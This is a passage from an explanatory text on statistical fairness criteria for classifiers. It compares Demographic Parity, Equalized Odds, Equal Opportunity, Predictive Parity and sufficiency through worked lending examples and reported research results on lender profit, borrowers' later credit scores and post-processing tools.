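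Equal Opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its maximum profit, while Demographic Parity cost it 30.2%. Black people who would not have defaulted had a much harder time qualifying than other non-defaulters under the maximum-profit and race-blind policies, but an easier time under Demographic Parity.

Equalized Odds cost the lender more than twice as much as Equal Opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people. Under Equal Opportunity, the lender could still use those more accurate predictions to screen out white defaulters. Under Equalized Odds, it had to classify everyone as poorly as the group whose defaults were hardest to predict, as in the example with 44 approved defaulters. It therefore lent more cautiously, which made it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get a loan.

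This is an early result, and the percentages depend heavily on its assumptions. Someone who falls behind on any account is not necessarily a bad risk for a particular loan. At a score of 620, the default rate was 18% across all accounts but about 2% on individual new loans. Hardt and colleagues used the broader definition of default because it made the difference between Equal Opportunity and Equalized Odds easier to see.

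In *Classification*, Hardt and his coauthors reanalyzed the data with a cost ratio of six to one but didn't state the profits because they considered the ratio too arbitrary. They also noted that the score can't be retrained from aggregate statistics, so the analysis may make every constraint look more expensive than it has to be. The differences between groups were still large. Under the maximum-profit policy, the TPR for Asian people was twice that for Black people. Under Demographic Parity, the FPR for Black people was more than three times that for Asian people.

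### Effects on borrowers' later scores

The profit figures describe the cost to the lender, but a loan also changes the borrower's prospects. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this by assuming that a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. Suppose a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default subtracts 150. A borrower who repays with probability p can expect a change of

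75p − 150(1 − p)

This is positive if p is above 2/3. At a cost ratio of six to one, the lender needs p to be above 6/7. Applicants with p between 2/3 and 6/7 are unprofitable for the lender but would, on average, benefit from a loan. Below 2/3, a loan hurts both sides on average.

Applied to the loan example, these numbers show that Equalized Odds guarantees little about later scores. In group 1, 48 repayments and 8 defaults raise the average applicant's score by 24 points. In group 2, 24 repayments and 14 defaults lower it by 3 points. The group with more defaulters falls further behind even though the error rates are identical. In the version that approves 28 defaulters and satisfies only Equal Opportunity, the average applicant in group 2 loses 24 points.

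Liu and colleagues assume that any loan that is profitable for the lender also raises the borrower's expected score, so a lender interested only in profit never lowers a group's average score. As a lender lends to more of the group, the average rises to a peak and then falls, eventually below where it started. A fairness constraint helps the disadvantaged group if it moves the lender toward the peak, but harms the group if it pushes the lender too far past it.

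Both Demographic Parity and Equal Opportunity can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline for the disadvantaged group. Decline is a particular risk when that group is small. Most of the lender's profit then comes from the larger group, so the lender sets the common rate to suit that group and gives the smaller one too many loans.

Equal Opportunity often carries less risk than Demographic Parity of lowering the disadvantaged group's average credit score. Liu and colleagues prove this for a case in which the groups' score distributions have the same shape but one is shifted downward, and the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score. They also assume that lending to everyone above the disadvantaged group's average would raise that average. Under these assumptions, Equal Opportunity raises the average whenever Demographic Parity does, and for some range of group sizes it raises the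 average while Demographic Parity lowers it.

But Equal Opportunity can reduce lending to the group it is meant to protect. Suppose a profit-maximizing lender approves 27 of the 30 repayers in group 2 and 8 defaulters, and keeps its original decisions for group 1. Group 2 then has a lower selection rate than group 1, 35% against 56%, but a higher TPR, 0.90 against 0.80. To equalize the TPRs, the lender would choose a value between 0.80 and 0.90 and so approve fewer people from group 2, whereas Demographic Parity would make it approve more. Liu and colleagues attribute cases like this to high inequality within the disadvantaged group, and conclude that there is no general rule for which constraint gives better outcomes.

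They add that if a lender systematically underestimates a group's scores, it lends the group too little, so a constraint that increases lending is more likely to help. If a lender can predict how loans affect scores, they suggest maximizing the disadvantaged group's average score subject to a limit on lost profit, a more direct policy that requires no comparison between groups.

The model covers a single round of lending and leaves a refused applicant's score unchanged. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) allow refusals to lower scores too, and ask whether the lender might recover the cost of a fairer policy once borrowers return. Their simulation draws 500,000 Black and white applicants from the Federal Reserve data. A repayment adds 75 points to an applicant's score, a default subtracts 150 and a refusal subtracts 50. The lender chooses a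 weight from 0 to 1 for fairness relative to its own losses.

When fairness meant reducing the rejection rate of the worse-off group, a lender that gave fairness a weight below about 0.19 could have chosen a higher weight that was better for itself or that group and worse for neither. At a weight of 0.19, the threshold for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, and the threshold for white applicants stayed the same. When fairness meant closing the gap in rejection rates, the lender also raised the threshold for white applicants, who were the majority, and its losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

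Those simulations counted all rejections, so they bear more directly on Demographic Parity. The theory in the same paper also covers a variant of Equal Opportunity that counts only rejections of people who would repay. If a refusal damages people's creditworthiness more than a default does, a lender can do better on this measure by refusing more of them, because the refused applicants become less likely to repay and fewer of them count as wrongly refused. A lender that measures its success by accuracy can also benefit from harming applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated loans that could only lower a borrower's score, and found that lending more to Black applicants improved the lender's later accuracy because rejection had become the correct decision for more of them.

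### Post-processing in eight domains

Hardt and colleagues assumed that the lender knows each group's exact error rates at every threshold. In practice, the lender has to estimate them from a sample, and the adjustment can fail. In September 2026, Narla published an evaluation of ThresholdOptimizer in eight settings, with up to three types of model in each. The table gives the TPR or FPR gap between the most and least favored groups before and after the tool applied an Equalized Odds constraint.

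| Setting | Groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Race | 0.701 → 0.654 | 0.686 → 0.731 | 1.000 → 0.659 |
| Income | Race | 0.728 → 0.314 | 0.732 → 0.836 | 0.767 → 0.417 |
| Law school | Race | 0.543 → 0.060 | not tested | 0.528 → 0.007 |
| Law school, different data preparation | Race | 0.543 → 0.061 | 0.524 → 0.472 | 0.518 → 0.016 |
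| Consumer loans | Income band | 0.038 → 0.047 | not tested | 0.053 → 0.049 |
| Agricultural loans | Business type | 0.005 → 0.047 | not tested | 0.073 → 0.177 |
| Healthcare | Race | 0.034 → 0.030 | 0.053 → 0.071 | 0.056 → 0.039 |
| School mathematics | Sex | 0.204 → 0.188 | 0.263 → 0.180 | 0.314 → 0.114 |

The gap narrowed in 15 of the 21 cases and widened in six. It narrowed in 12 of the 14 cases where it had been above 0.2, but in only three of the seven where it had been below 0.1. An additional test on credit-card data fits this pattern, as all three models started with gaps below 0.02 and all three gaps widened. The count for large gaps somewhat overstates the method's success, because two of the eight evaluations use the same law school data.

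Narla's main figures are for a Demographic Parity constraint, which the tool can also apply. The constraint reduced the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 0.05.

Much of the apparent harm came from how Narla measured the gaps and fitted the thresholds. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and a rate calculated from one person can only be 0 or 1. Removing these tiny groups reduced gradient boosting's initial gap from 1.000 to 0.296. The random forests had almost memorized their training data, so thresholds chosen on those data worked badly on new people. When Narla dropped groups with fewer than 30 test records or chose the thresholds on separate data, all five large-gap failures under Demographic Parity became improvements. The only two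 large-gap failures under Equalized Odds are random forests on the COMPAS and income data, both of which contain tiny groups, so these failures may have similar causes.

The results are also a poor measure of how much performance is lost by imposing a fairness constraint. The original models used a standard decision threshold, while ThresholdOptimizer chose thresholds that maximized balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies among positives and among negatives. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the constraint and the new objective. For consumer loans, gradient boosting originally predicted default for fewer than 4% of borrowers. After the adjustment, it predicted default for about 40% in every income band, although only 20% of borrowers in the data had defaulted.

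## Predictive Parity: equal precision

A classifier satisfies Predictive Parity when the people it selects have the same chance of a positive outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b) for all groups a and b

The original lender fails predictive parity even though its error rates are equal in both groups. Of the applicants it approves, 86% repay in group 1 and 63% in group 2.

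According to *Classification*, Einhorn and Bass considered equal precision in employment testing as early as 1971. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) note in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* that precision is called the hit rate in predictive policing and the click-through rate in online advertising.

The argument for Predictive Parity takes the perspective of the decision-maker rather than the person being judged (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*). When precision is equal, a loan officer who knows only that the classifier approved an applicant can rely on the approval equally, whichever group the applicant belongs to. Equal precision also rules out the bad track record that careless selection can create for one group under Demographic Parity, because borrowers in both groups default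 at the same rate.

### One name for two conditions

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses "Predictive Parity" to mean only equal precision at a given threshold. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, also require equal false omission rates, and acknowledge the other usage in a footnote. A less ambiguous name for this stricter condition is sufficiency. It means that once an auditor knows the lender's decision about an applicant, learning the applicant's group does not help them predict whether the applicant would repay.

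The difference matters in practice, because a lender's own repayment records are enough to check precision but not the false omission rate.

### How a lender can equalize precision

The original lender can raise group 2's precision by approving fewer people, or lower group 1's by approving more defaulters.

| | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Selection rate | TPR | Precision | False omission rate |
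|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1**, original | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| **Group 2**, original | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| **Group 2**, stricter | 18 of 30 | 3 of 70 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| **Group 2**, very strict | 6 of 30 | 1 of 70 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| **Group 1**, laxer | 48 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

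Predictive Parity sets no minimum on how many people in a group the lender approves. The stricter lender approves 18 repayers and 3 defaulters in group 2, which gives both groups a precision of 6/7. But 12 of group 2's 30 repayers now go without a loan, up from 6. The very strict lender also satisfies Predictive Parity, and it refuses 24 of the 30. It could reach this result without any new information by randomly rejecting two-thirds of the 21 people the stricter lender approves, since a random cut leaves precision unchanged on average.

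The laxer policy for group 1 also meets the condition, by giving 20 more loans to defaulters in that group. Neither approach gives a loan to anyone in group 2 who would not otherwise have received one.

Stricter lending can also benefit a group. In the credit-score model from *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, the original lender lowers group 2's average score by 3 points, while the stricter one raises it by 9 because it makes 11 fewer bad loans, though also 6 fewer good ones.

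### Adding the false omission rate

Requiring sufficiency might seem to stop a lender from being too strict, since it also counts the repayers among the people refused. In the loan example it makes matters worse for group 2. Every applicant is either approved or refused, so

base rate = selection rate × precision + (1 − selection rate) × false omission rate

Suppose the lender keeps its decisions for group 1, which have a precision of 6/7 and a false omission rate of 3/11. For group 2 to match both, the equation allows only one selection rate, about 4.7%. Out of 300 applicants from group 2, the lender would approve 12 repayers and 2 defaulters and refuse the other 78 repayers. The stricter lender's false omission rate in group 2 was too low to match group 1's, and raising it requires refusing more people who would repay.

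Writing the equation for each group and subtracting gives a general result:

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates / (precision − false omission rate)

The denominator is below 1 for any classifier that makes mistakes, so under sufficiency the selection rates differ by more than the base rates do. Here a 30-percentage-point gap in repayment becomes a 51-point gap in approvals. Under Equalized Odds, the approval gap is instead the repayment gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, or 18 points.

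### Calibrated scores

Sufficiency can also apply to scores, where it requires each score value to correspond to the same chance of a positive outcome in every group. Calibration within groups is slightly stronger because the score must also equal that chance. For example, among applicants who score 0.7, 70% repay in each group.

If 82% of people with a credit score of 620 repay in every group, an analyst can convert that score to a probability by relabeling it as 0.82, and do the same for every other value. *Classification* proves that this relabeling always turns a score that satisfies sufficiency into a calibrated one, and so treats the two conditions as essentially equivalent.

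A calibrated score can still predict individual outcomes poorly. A lender could score every applicant at their group's base rate, 0.60 in group 1 and 0.30 in group 2. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, call this kind of score "pathological", but it is perfectly calibrated within groups. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender would approve all of group 1 and none of group 2 without considering any other information about the applicants.

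### Why a threshold can break Predictive Parity

Even an informative, perfectly calibrated score can produce decisions with unequal precision. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.6, and the approved applicants are as follows.

| | People scoring 0.9 | People scoring 0.6 | Expected repayers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 40 | 40 | 36 + 24 = 60 | 60/80 = 0.75 |
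| **Group 2** | 10 | 40 | 9 + 24 = 33 | 33/50 = 0.66 |

Chouldechova explains that well-calibrated scores can fail Predictive Parity because precision is the average score of the people approved, and more of group 1's approved applicants score well above the threshold. The exception is a score with only two values, because everyone the lender approves then has the same score.

If a score satisfies Demographic Parity or Equalized Odds, so do the decisions that any common threshold produces. Sufficiency doesn't guarantee Predictive Parity in the same way, because it requires each score to correspond to the same outcome rate in every group but doesn't restrict how many people in each group have that score.

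The lender could restore equal precision by approving only 10 of the 40 people in group 2 who score 0.6. It would then expect 15 repayments from 20 loans, a precision of 0.75. But 30 people in group 2 would lose their loans, while everyone in group 1 with the same score and the same chance of repaying would keep theirs. An auditor who sees group 2's original precision of 0.66 might infer that the lender held that group to a lower standard, when it used one standard for everybody.

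### What ordinary training achieves

Training a model only to minimize its prediction error often brings its scores close to sufficiency. The best possible score is the true probability of a positive outcome given everything known about a person, including their group, and that score is calibrated within groups by definition. A model whose scores come close to it must therefore be nearly calibrated within groups.

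Liu and colleagues make this precise. They define the calibration gap as the average distance between a person's score and the actual rate of positive outcomes among people in the same group with the same score. When the model's error is measured by squared loss, they prove that

calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss)

where the excess loss is how much worse the model does than the best possible score. An excess loss of 0.0001 guarantees an average gap of at most 0.04. The guarantee is weaker for small groups: for one that makes up 10% of the population, the corresponding limit is about 0.06.

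The model does not have to use group membership directly, but if group matters to the outcome, it needs features that stand in for it. Suppose two equally large groups have identical features, but 80% of the first group and 60% of the second repay their loans. The model's best estimate of the repayment probability is 0.7 for everyone, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

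The experiments agree with the theory. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training on census income data and on records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, gave fairly well-calibrated scores for many groupings, including some the model had no direct information about. *Classification* reports that a random forest predicting income in California, Texas and Florida also gave scores that were close to calibrated for both sexes and for the three largest racial groups.

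One objection to requiring sufficiency is that it changes little if models usually satisfy it anyway. *Classification* warns that imposing it "may not be much of an intervention". Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration should satisfy only people already comfortable with unconstrained machine learning in the application at hand. For example, if someone thinks ordinary credit scores treat a group unfairly, a test that those scores pass will do little to address the concern.

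The objection is strong against sufficiency as a test of scores. It doesn't apply to decisions, because thresholding can create large gaps in precision between groups. Closing those gaps takes a real intervention, which raises the question of who it would make worse off.

### Benger and Ligett's algorithm

Benger and Ligett presented an exact method at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning for finding the yes-or-no rule with the smallest expected loss among rules that satisfy sufficiency. The method starts from a score that is calibrated within groups and takes a limited number of values, such as COMPAS's ten. The resulting rule can depend on group membership and use random draws.

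The method is easiest to picture as a graph with precision on the horizontal axis and the false omission rate on the vertical axis. Each decision rule for a group is a point, and better rules lie toward the lower right. A lender that picks at random is at the point where both rates equal the group's base rate. For a given selection rate, the base-rate equation confines the possible points to a straight line through that point. The lender gets farthest toward the lower right on this line by approving the highest scores first, with a lottery among people at the last score if not all of them can be approved. Mixing this rule with a pure lottery reaches every point in between. Repeating this for every selection rate fills in the group's feasible region.

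Sufficiency requires every group to be at the same point, so the point has to lie where the feasible regions overlap. For two groups, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Calculate the boundary of each group's region from its scores and the share of the group at each score.
2. For each level of precision, find the lowest false omission rate that each group can reach, and take the higher of the two. This traces the boundary of the overlap.
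3. Split that boundary into stretches that each follow a single formula, and find the point with the smallest expected loss on each by solving a quadratic equation and checking the ends.
4. Convert the best point into a probability of approval for each score in each group.

The best point always lies on the boundary of the overlap, but it usually lies on only one group's own boundary. The lender could make better decisions for the other group but has to make them worse to match.

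An invented example from Benger and Ligett, recast here as loan applications, illustrates the drawback. Group X has 15 people scoring 0.9, 15 scoring 0.7, 30 scoring 0.5, 30 scoring 0.2 and 10 scoring 0.1. Group Y has 40 scoring 0.85, 45 scoring 0.3 and 15 scoring 0.12. A lender that wants to be right as often as possible approves everyone who scores above 0.5.

| | People approved | Precision | False omission rate | Accuracy |
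|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group X**, threshold | 30 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| **Group Y**, threshold | 40 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| **Group X**, sufficiency | 30 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| **Group Y**, sufficiency | about 37 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The score predicts better for group Y, so the algorithm keeps the decisions about group X unchanged and makes those about group Y less accurate. One way is to approve each person in group Y scoring 0.85 with a probability of about 84% and everyone else in the group with a probability of about 5%. As under Equalized Odds, the group that is harder to predict limits how accurate the decisions about the other group can be, and nobody in the harder-to-predict group gains from the change.

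### Results on real data

Benger and Ligett tested the algorithm on three datasets, comparing it on each with a classifier that only maximizes accuracy. The first is the Federal Reserve credit-score data, restricted to white and Black people. The second is COMPAS, with the same two groups and reoffending as the positive outcome. The third is ACS Income, drawn from a US Census Bureau survey, where the task is to predict whether Californians earn more than $50,000 a year and the groups are men and women.

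| | Credit scores | COMPAS | ACS Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | white / Black | white / Black | men / women |
| Precision before | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| Precision after | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| False omission rate before | 0.20 / 0.13 | 0.33 / 0.36 | 0.17 / 0.14 |
| False omission rate after | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 0.8819 → 0.8676 | 0.6629 → 0.6563 | 0.8190 → 0.8167 |

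Accuracy falls by at most 1.4 percentage points, but it is a poor guide to what happens to the groups. Selection rates, which can be calculated from these results using the base-rate equation, change much more.

On the credit scores, the approval rate falls by 16 to 19 percentage points for Black people and by at most about 5 for white people. The share of refused Black applicants who would not have defaulted rises from 13% to 23%. On COMPAS, the share of Black defendants classified as likely to reoffend rises by 9 to 11 points. On ACS Income, the share of men predicted to have a high income rises by about 3 points, and the share of women falls by about 2.5. In all three cases, the gap in selection rates widens to the disadvantage of the group that already had less of the benefit or more of the burden.

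The COMPAS figures are only illustrative, because Benger and Ligett gave each of the ten scores its overall reoffending rate and assumed that this rate held for both races. In a more realistic test on ACS Income, they trained a model, calibrated its scores on the training data and checked the decisions on new people, repeating this over 100 random splits. The average gap in precision shrank from 0.036 to 0.005, and the gap in false omission rates from 0.033 to 0.004. They also prove that if no calibrated score is off by more than some amount, neither gap can exceed twice that amount.

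The algorithm can also optimize for goals other than accuracy. Benger and Ligett used it to find the rule closest to Equalized Odds that still satisfies sufficiency. On the credit scores, this lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 0.8659.

With more groups, the method may find no useful solution. Each additional group has its own feasible region, so the overlap can only shrink. If no overlap remains, sufficiency can be satisfied only by treating everyone in some group alike, for instance by approving all of one group and none of another. Benger and Ligett suggest aiming for small gaps instead of exact equality in such cases.

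### When the best rule refuses the best applicants

Sufficiency requires lotteries because it constrains two rates at once. Equal precision alone looks easier to satisfy, since a lender can usually find a suitable threshold for each group. Baumann and colleagues proved in 2022 that the most profitable rule does use a threshold for each group, but that the threshold can be a maximum score, so that the lender approves a group's lowest scorers and refuses its highest.

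Precision determines the average profit per loan, so once the lender has settled on a common precision above its break-even point, it earns the most by approving as many people as it can at that precision. If the target is above a group's base rate, the lender starts with the best applicants and lowers the threshold until precision falls to the target. If the target is below the base rate, precision is too high even when the lender approves everyone. In group 1, where 60 of 100 applicants would repay, a lender that needed a precision of 0.50 would have to refuse 20 applicants who were certain to repay and approve the other 80.

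Baumann and colleagues simulated a bank that earns 7 on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default, so it expects to profit from lending to anyone with more than a 30% chance of repaying. They varied the relative size of two groups.

| | Base rate | Precision with one threshold of 0.30 | Whom the bank approves under equal precision, groups the same size | Whom it approves when the better-off group is one-tenth the size |
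|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worse-off group** | 0.39 | 0.51 | above 0.44 | above 0.37 |
| **Better-off group** | 0.60 | 0.63 | above 0.08 | below 0.84 |
| **Common precision** | | | 0.60 | 0.56 |

When the groups are the same size, the bank refuses people in the worse-off group who have a 40% chance of repaying and approves people in the other group who have a 10% chance. When the better-off group is small, changing decisions about the larger group would cost the bank too much, so it refuses the small group's best applicants to lower that group's precision.

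This extreme result depends on the bank's low break-even point. A profit-seeking lender would not choose a common precision below break-even, so it will refuse a group's best applicants only if lending to the whole group would be profitable. For a lender that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, more than 6/7 of the group would have to repay. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) reach a compatible conclusion in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*. The most accurate rules under equal precision are ordinary thresholds for each group if the classifier's performance differs only moderately between groups, but equal precision can lead to unfairness within a group if performance differs widely.

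Holding the worse-off group to a higher standard requires no such special conditions. Baumann and colleagues expect it to be common when groups have similarly shaped score distributions, and they also find it in the COMPAS data, where selection means detention. Their example is a judge who considers releasing someone who reoffends ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not. Without a fairness constraint, the judge detains everyone whose risk is above 0.15, and precision is 0.42 for white defendants and 0.50 for the others. To equalize precision, the judge raises the threshold for white defendants to 0.27 and lowers it for the others to 0.05, which means detaining nearly all of the others.

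In lending, the group with the lower base rate has the lower precision, so to equalize precision the lender approves fewer of its members. In detention, the group with the higher base rate has the higher precision, so the judge detains more of its members, on weaker evidence. Both adjustments hurt the group that was already worse off. Baumann (2025), in the dissertation *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, writes that such results raise the question of whether these interventions are appropriate at all.

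Full sufficiency can also make a rule unfair within a group. Baumann and colleagues call a rule fair within a group if nobody it selects has a lower chance of a positive outcome than someone it refuses in the same group. They prove that the best rule under sufficiency breaks this principle in every group but one. In group Y, for example, it refuses people who score 0.85 and selects people who score 0.3.

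### More than two outcomes

Many classifiers choose among more than two categories. A university might predict whether a student will drop out, still be enrolled or graduate. Grazioso and colleagues propose a version of Predictive Parity for such cases:

P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, A = a) = P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, A = b) for every category k and all groups a and b

Among students predicted to drop out, the share who actually do must be the same in every group, and the other two predictions must also be correct equally often across groups. With only two categories, approvals must be correct equally often in every group, and so must refusals. This is equivalent to sufficiency and stricter than equal precision alone. With three or more categories, the requirement is weaker than sufficiency because it ignores which of the other outcomes occurs when a prediction is wrong. For example, predictions of graduation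 could be equally reliable in two groups even if most of the students wrongly predicted to graduate dropped out in one group and were still enrolled in the other.

Grazioso and colleagues measure violations by the largest gap in precision between any two groups in any category. They compare this measure with the common shortcut of testing one category against all the others combined. In the student data, they form groups by combining gender with whether a student is international. In a census dataset, they divide adults into three categories by income and education, and compare men with women.

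| | Largest gap across categories | Gaps when testing one category at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Students, by gender and international status | 0.63 | 0.38, 0.53, 0.33 |
| Adults, by sex | 0.065 | 0.038, 0.046, 0.039 |

The shortcut gave a smaller gap every time, which Grazioso and colleagues present as evidence that the shortcut understates unfairness. For precision, much of this follows from how they calculated the figures. Testing one category gives that category's gap, which can't exceed the largest gap for the same predictions. The largest gap is higher than all three figures beside it because the researchers averaged over ten test samples, and the worst category can change from one sample to the next. An auditor who ran all three tests on each sample and kept the largest gap would get the same answer as the new measure. The risk is that an auditor tests only one category and assumes it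 represents the rest.

The gap of 0.63 for students also calls for caution. With ten test samples, four groups and three predictions, some of the precision estimates are based on few people, and the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

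## How use of the recorded outcome separates the measures

An auditor needs to know who repaid to check any error-based measure, but not to check Demographic Parity. Demographic Parity depends only on the joint distribution of (Ŷ, A), while the error-based measures depend on the joint distribution of (Ŷ, Y, A).

Demographic Parity depends only on the joint distribution of decision and group, which is how common each combination of the two is. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, there are four combinations. Recording the outcome as well splits each one into repayers and defaulters, which makes eight. The lender that chose group 2's borrowers carefully and the one that held a lottery have the same four frequencies but different sets of eight, so their results are identical under Demographic Parity and very different under every error-based measure.

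### Three independence statements

*Classification* sorts the dozens of proposed group measures into three basic conditions. Each requires that one variable carry no information about another. In the table, ⊥ means "is independent of", and the auditor already knows the variable after the bar.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| **Independence** (Demographic Parity) | Ŷ ⊥ A | An applicant's group says nothing about the decision |
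| **Separation** (Equalized Odds) | Ŷ ⊥ A ∣ Y | Among people with the same outcome, group says nothing about the decision |
| **Sufficiency** | Y ⊥ A ∣ Ŷ | Among people with the same decision, group says nothing about the outcome |

Equal Opportunity requires separation only for people with Y = 1, and Predictive Parity requires sufficiency only for people with Ŷ = 1.

Equalized Odds is Demographic Parity applied twice, once among repayers and once among defaulters. Under this measure, the groups' overall selection rates may differ only because their recorded outcomes differ. An auditor could instead split applicants by another variable, such as education, and require equal selection rates at each level. The lender or employer could then treat people with different levels of education differently, so the choice of variable determines which differences count as legitimate. *Classification*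 warns against splitting by a variable that the decision-maker uses to discriminate. If an employer demands needless qualifications because one group is less likely to have them, comparing only people with equal qualifications hides the discrimination.

Measures that use Y still don't account for how a decision was made. Hardt and colleagues call a measure "oblivious" if it depends only on decisions (or scores), outcomes and groups, and they use two invented scoring systems to prove a limit on all such measures. One system combines a person's group, or a stand-in for it, with a second feature that depends only on the outcome. The other uses a single feature, such as wealth, that differs between groups and directly determines the chance of repayment. Many people would call the first system profiling and accept the second. But Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that scores, outcomes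 and groups have the same joint distribution in both systems, which means no oblivious measure can distinguish them.

### The selection gap under Equalized Odds

The recorded outcome also links the two families of measures arithmetically. Everyone the lender approves either repays or defaults, so a group's selection rate is the weighted average from the loan example, with p for the base rate:

selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

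Under Equalized Odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups and only p differs. Subtracting group 2's selection rate from group 1's gives

selection gap = TPR × (p₁ − p₂) − FPR × (p₁ − p₂) = (TPR − FPR) × (p₁ − p₂)

For the original lender this is (0.80 − 0.20) × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.18, the difference between approving 56% and 38%.

The factor TPR − FPR measures how well the lender distinguishes repayers from defaulters. It is 0 for a lender that decides by coin flip and 1 for a lender that makes no mistakes. Under Equalized Odds, the gap in approvals is therefore smaller than the gap in repayment unless the lender makes no mistakes, and it widens as the lender's predictions improve. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 in both groups, the gap in approvals would grow from 18 points to 24.

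If error rates differ between the groups, the selection gap has further terms. Writing Δ for group 1's figure minus group 2's, and taking means over the two groups, the exact formula is

selection gap = (mean TPR − mean FPR) × Δp + mean p × ΔTPR + (1 − mean p) × ΔFPR

When the lender meets Demographic Parity by approving 28 repayers and 28 defaulters in group 2, the first term is 0.17, close to the 0.18 under Equalized Odds. The second is −0.06 because repayers in group 2 have a better chance of approval than those in group 1, and the third is −0.11 because defaulters do too. The terms add up to zero because the lender uses differences in error rates to offset the gap in approval rates that the difference in base rates still creates.

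### The perfect classifier

Suppose the lender approved exactly the people who would repay, so that Ŷ = Y. It would satisfy Equalized Odds and have a precision of 1 and a false omission rate of 0 in both groups, so it would pass every error-based test. But it would approve 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, failing Demographic Parity by 30 percentage points. The ratio of the selection rates would be 0.5, well below the four-fifths threshold.

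To satisfy Demographic Parity, this lender would have to make at least 30 decisions it knew were mistakes. It could approve 30 defaulters in group 2, refuse 30 repayers in group 1, or do some of each.

Hardt and colleagues consider it a serious defect that Demographic Parity can rule out a perfect predictor, which "can hardly be considered discriminatory" because it represents what actually happens. In their view, Equalized Odds has the advantage that better prediction makes it easier to satisfy, which aligns a company's interest in accuracy with the public's interest in fairness.

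Better predictions make Equalized Odds easier to satisfy only in the sense that they give the lender more ways to comply. A gain in accuracy can also create a gap between the groups' error rates. If the original lender bought better data on group 1 alone and judged everyone in that group correctly, its overall accuracy would rise from 80% to 90%. But its TPR would be 1 in group 1 and still 0.80 in group 2, so it would no longer satisfy Equalized Odds.

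### Rewarding accuracy or preserving inequality

The same test can be used to argue against error-based measures. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, call a measure "bias preserving" if a classifier that predicts its labels without error always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" if such a classifier can fail it. Equalized Odds, Equal Opportunity and calibration are bias preserving, while Demographic Parity is bias transforming. They use "bias" to mean any systematic preference for giving one group positive decisions, whatever its cause. A classifier can therefore reproduce an unequal pattern in the labels in full and still satisfy a bias-preserving measure.

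In their hiring example, an employer trains a model on past applicants, with Y = 1 for those it hired. A model that predicts Y perfectly copies the preferences of past hiring managers, and it passes every error-based test because those tests use the managers' choices as the correct answers. The employer could choose a more objective-sounding outcome and set Y = 1 for people who passed probation, but a hostile workplace can make members of one group fail, and the employer has no probation record for anyone it never hired.

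Wachter and colleagues also discuss the algorithm that set A-level grades in 2020, when England's main school-leaving exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It adjusted pupils' predicted grades to match their schools' past results, which raised grades at small private schools and lowered them at large state schools. Strong pupils at weak schools got lower grades than they deserved, an error the authorities corrected by using teachers' predictions. An algorithm that correctly predicted every pupil's exam result would have avoided that error and passed every error-based test, but it would still have reproduced whatever disadvantages had held back pupils at the weaker schools.

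Some of the tests that European courts use for indirect discrimination match Demographic Parity, which Wachter and colleagues define as each group receiving the same share of the positive decisions as of the negative ones. In the loan example, group 2 receives 40% of the approvals and 58% of the refusals. This disparity is not automatically unlawful, because the lender can argue that it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means, and lending only to people who can repay is a plausible aim. Wachter and colleagues think an employer or lender that relies on a bias-preserving measure should expect to have to make that argument. They recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions about individuals, but accept that readers who see nothing wrong with existing inequality can reject their reasoning.

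The terms "bias preserving" and "bias transforming" sound like judgments, but the definition depends only on whether a perfect classifier always satisfies the measure. A rule that each group's approvals must be proportional to the length of its members' surnames would count as bias transforming, because a perfect classifier can fail it. Whether preserving the pattern in Y is good or bad depends on what Y records and how the pattern arose.

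Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) made the underlying assumptions explicit in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the data reflect reasonably well the qualities that matter for the decision. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not actually differ in those qualities, so a recorded difference comes from how people collected the data or from circumstances that should not count.

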